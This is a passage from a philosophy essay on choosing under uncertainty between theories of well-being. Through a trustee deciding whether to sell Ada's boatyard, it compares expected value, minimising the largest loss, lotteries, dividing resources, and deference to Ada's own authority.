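Barry and Tomlin write about what a person may permissibly do now, whereas Ada's trustee wants to know what Ada should be able to do next year. The trustee can still use their method by scoring the yard itself, separately scoring Ada's freedom to leave it, and weighting the second score by her confidence in theories that count that freedom. This avoids the risk of counting Ada's freedom twice, as the tiebreaker might. A trustee with no confidence in those theories would give the second score no weight.

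### Comparing one theory's units with another's

Barry and Tomlin concede that their proposal makes it harder to find a common scale for the theories, because it adds a second kind of value to compare. They do not know whether the comparison is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to attempt it.

One way to compare the two theories is to start from a value they share. Hedonism and an objective list that includes pleasure both count pleasure as good for Ada, so the trustee can treat a year of easier days as worth 5 on both. She then asks a list theorist how many of those years would be worth giving up for a year's work on the boat. If the answer is two, the work is worth 10, and the list favours keeping the yard by 10 − 5 = 5 a year. If she is equally confident in the two theories, the result is a tie that she can explain.

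The method works less well for the desire theory. If Ada wants a hot bath and enjoys it, both theories count the bath as good for her. But hedonism measures the benefit by how pleasant the bath is, and the desire theory measures it by how much she wanted it. A bath that Ada barely wanted but greatly enjoyed would give the trustee a different exchange rate from a cigarette that Ada craved but hardly enjoyed.

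A second approach assumes that all the theories use a single scale. This is more plausible for well-being than for morality in general, because hedonists and desire theorists both make claims about how good Ada's life is for her. But two hedonists could agree about every choice anyone could face, even though one thinks that all pleasures and pains matter twice as much as the other does. Nothing in Ada's life could be evidence for one view over the other, and I doubt that the two hedonists really disagree. Yet the trustee's decision could depend on which of them she believed, because doubling the value of retirement in the two-year calculation made selling the best plan.

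The third approach adjusts the scales so that each theory's influence is proportional to the chooser's confidence in it. Ted Lockhart, who wrote the first modern book on moral uncertainty, proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. In the boatyard case, that gap is already 10 on both. Now suppose a second buyer offers to employ Ada as an overworked labourer, which would be worth −10 on hedonism and 0 on the desire theory. Hedonism's gap is now 20, so the difference between selling and keeping is only half of the gap on hedonism but still all of it on the desire theory. The trustee would therefore have to keep the yard because of an offer that nobody would accept.

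Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord avoid this by equalising how widely each theory's values vary over all possible options, not just those available. The trustee then has to decide how much weight to give each possible life when measuring the spread. If she gives a lot of weight to lives of terrible pain, hedonism's values will be more spread out, so Ada's easier days will count for less after the adjustment. According to the encyclopedia, there is no obvious non-arbitrary way to choose the weights.

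Expected value therefore remains neutral in justification and application, but whether it is neutral in effect depends on the exchange rate. A trustee who set the rate in favour of achievement could follow the objective list theory in every decision, with or without a tiebreaker.

### Minimising the largest loss

A cautious trustee might try to avoid any plan that would be very bad for Ada on either theory. For each plan, she works out how far Ada would fall short of the best result on each theory, which is 10 in both cases. She then chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

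| Plan in the original case | Loss if hedonism is true | Loss if the desire theory is true | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep for good | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep, then follow the good signal | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Keep for a year, then sell regardless | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Among the first three plans, waiting for the signal wins. In the mirror case, selling and then following the signal also wins, because its losses are 1 and 6. This looks like a defence of the tiebreaker that treats the two theories alike.

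The last row undermines this argument, because the trustee can do better by keeping the yard for a year and then selling it whatever she has learned. The method rewards her for dividing Ada's time between the theories, whether or not she learns anything. The figure of 6 is also only an average. If hedonism is true, there is an 80% chance that the signal is right and Ada loses one year, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and she loses both. A trustee worried about the worst that could actually happen would count the loss as 10, and waiting for the signal would then be no safer than keeping the yard for good.

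Settling for second best is sometimes sensible. The encyclopedia uses Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. The first will probably relieve it. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If death is worth −100, a cure 100 and relief 90, picking between the two uncertain drugs is worth 0 on average, so Jill should choose the first drug. Ada's compromise year has no such advantage, because it is worth 5 on average, the same as selling or keeping for good.

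The method also ignores how likely each theory is. This might suit someone with no idea what probabilities to assign, and MacAskill and colleagues mention a similar argument for "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. But the trustee does have credences. Suppose she has 20% confidence in hedonism and 80% in the desire theory, and the theories balance because a year of retirement is worth 20 on hedonism and a year at the yard is worth 5 on the desire theory. Selling now risks a loss of 10, and every plan that begins with keeping the yard risks a loss of at least 20. So she sells, and in the mirror case she also begins by selling. The method will regularly favor the less likely theory in this way, because when two theories balance exactly, the one with more at stake is always the one she thinks less likely. The method therefore lacks neutrality of effect,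 and it needs a common scale as much as expected value does.

This method's justification is neutral between the theories, since a hedonist can be as cautious as anyone else, but the caution itself needs a defence. According to the encyclopedia, Lara Buchak thinks people who take risks for someone else should follow that person's attitude to risk, whereas Luc Bovens thinks they may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be. If Buchak is right and Ada has always been willing to gamble, her trustee shouldn't use this method.

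### Drawing lots and taking turns

All of these methods except the restricted rule require the trustee to compare amounts of value across theories, but a lottery doesn't. If she is 50% confident in hedonism and 25% confident in each of the other two theories, she can put two slips marked "sell" and two marked "keep" into a hat. The odds are the same in the mirror case, because they don't depend on which option Ada could reverse. A trustee who can't say which side has the stronger case could toss a coin.

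A lottery is neutral in application, and over many decisions it follows each theory roughly in proportion to the trustee's confidence in it. But it gives a theory no extra weight when the stakes are high, so it could select hedonism for the decision about Ada's kitchen and not for the one about her chronic pain. It also wastes information. With the good signal, drawing lots today is worth 5 and waiting is worth 6.5.

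Fairness is the usual reason for drawing lots, but it's a strange reason for drawing them between theories of well-being. If two patients need the same kidney, a lottery gives each an equal chance, but a trustee doesn't wrong hedonism by never following it. The better argument for a lottery is that it limits the trustee's own bias. If she looks after many people's affairs and has a weakness for family businesses, a lottery will stop her from settling every tie in their favour.

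She could divide her resources among the theories instead of leaving the result to chance. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their giving among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to their confidence in each theory. They report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute considers a general version, in which a person spends each theory's share of her resources as that theory recommends.

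Ada's projects may be harder to divide than money. Suppose the boat needs two years' work. If the trustee keeps the yard for one year, as the desire theory recommends, and then sells it, as hedonism recommends, Ada gets half a boat and a year of easy days. The desire theory may give half a boat no value, since she wanted to finish it. In the mirror case, a year of retirement followed by a year at the yard gives the same result.

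Taking turns between theories can also produce bad results across separate decisions. Suppose Ada can gain 1 on hedonism or 10 on the desire theory in one decision, and 10 on hedonism or 1 on the desire theory in the next. If a trustee follows hedonism first and the desire theory second, Ada gains 1 on each, whereas the opposite order would have given her 10 on each. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson once defended the view that people should always act on the moral theory they find most likely, but he gave it up because of a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that policy can lead someone to make a series of choices that every theory she takes seriously ranks below another series she could have chosen.

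Some philosophers imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the chooser's confidence in it. Hedonism's delegates could then give up the first decision in return for the second. This would prevent the bad sequence, but only if the trustee knew in advance what decisions were coming.

### Ada's authority over her own life

The trustee might also keep the tiebreaker but change the reason for it. She could say that the yard and the life are Ada's, and that nobody should close off a choice Ada is entitled to make. This is a claim about who may decide, and people can accept it whatever they think well-being is.

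In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) defend a similar position for governments. They argue that policymakers must not assume any theory of well-being, out of respect for persons. Policy should promote what the people it serves see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. They distinguish "personal welfare values", the values people see as bearing on their own well-being, from mere preferences.

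If the trustee took this approach, she would often not need to consider reversibility. If Ada thinks that finishing the boat is part of a good life for her, the trustee should keep the yard, and if Ada thinks that only pleasure matters, the trustee should sell it, even if the sale is final. The same holds in the mirror case. Likewise, an adviser who respected Agnes's authority would help her take her permanent vows. Reversibility matters only when the person has not made up her mind or can't be asked. If Ada is in hospital and nobody knows what she wants, keeping the yard in the original case, or selling it in the mirror case, leaves the decision for her. This is a good reason to use reversibility as a tiebreaker, but it applies to far fewer cases than the rule is meant to cover.

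Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, doubts that Haybron and Tiberius can do without a theory of well-being. They have to separate people's values about their own welfare from their other values, and explain why the values about welfare are a good guide to what benefits people. Hersch thinks they need a substantive theory for both. The trustee, for example, can't tell whether Ada's wish to finish the boat for her late husband's sake concerns her own welfare without some view of what welfare is.

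Hersch offers a compromise in place of their view. It combines a central idea from each family of theories, counting something as part of a person's well-being only if it is real and she both experiences and endorses it. He compares this to three friends who settle on watching volleyball because one likes ball games, one likes sports without physical contact and one likes team sports. He presents the compromise as a guide to policy, not as the truth about well-being. It doesn't settle much for Ada, because her work on the boat and her easier days in retirement could both qualify, and the three conditions don't show which is worth more. It also isn't neutral among the theories, because hedonists would have to stop counting the pleasures of the experience machine as part of well-being.

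An appeal to a person's authority to decide can avoid Hersch's objection if it isn't offered as a claim about welfare. People are entitled to sacrifice their own good. If Ada may decide to finish the boat for her husband's sake even though it will make her life worse, the trustee only has to find out whether the decision is Ada's, not whether the desire concerns Ada's welfare.

The appeal to authority thus has neutrality of justification, but the rule it justifies is no longer about what is best for Ada. How much this matters depends on the trustee's job. If the trustee is an adviser and Ada can decide for herself, it matters very little, because Ada will make the decision and the adviser can describe both lives to her without ranking them. If the trustee has a duty to do what is best for Ada, respecting Ada's authority may be right, but it doesn't show that the trustee has carried out that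 duty. And if the person has never had settled values, as with a young child, there is no present decision to respect.

The new reason also applies outside ties. If Ada's authority matters, it matters even when every theory implies that she should sell the yard and she wants to keep it. A trustee can't consistently appeal to her authority in close cases and ignore it in others. It also doesn't settle whose authority counts when a person changes. Margo's doctors would still have to choose between the woman who signed the document and the contented woman she is now.

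### What the trustee would have to say

If Ada, her sister or a court asked the trustee to explain her decision, "I chose the option we could reverse" would not be enough.

If she waited for facts, she should be able to say which facts and when she expected to learn them. "The surveyor reports on the 14th" would be specific enough, unlike "We'll see how it goes." She would also have to say what she planned to do if the report left the theories balanced.

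If the trustee used expected value, she would have to reveal her exchange rate between pleasure and fulfilled desire, how confident she was in each theory, and how much she thought the uncertainty would harm Ada. If she minimised the largest loss instead, she would need the same exchange rate. She would also have to say whether the caution was Ada's or her own, and admit that the method might have required her to sell next year whatever happened in between.

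A lottery requires the least explanation, but the trustee should announce the odds before she draws, since otherwise nobody could tell whether she would have accepted the other result. She would also have to tell Ada that she had found no better reason for either choice. Ada may not like hearing that, since her family spent decades building the yard.

If the trustee appealed to Ada's authority, she would have to say whether she was carrying out a decision Ada had already made or saving one for Ada to make later. She could not also tell Ada that keeping the yard was better for her. If Ada had a miserable year and asked why anyone had thought it would do her good, the trustee would have to answer that she had never claimed it would.
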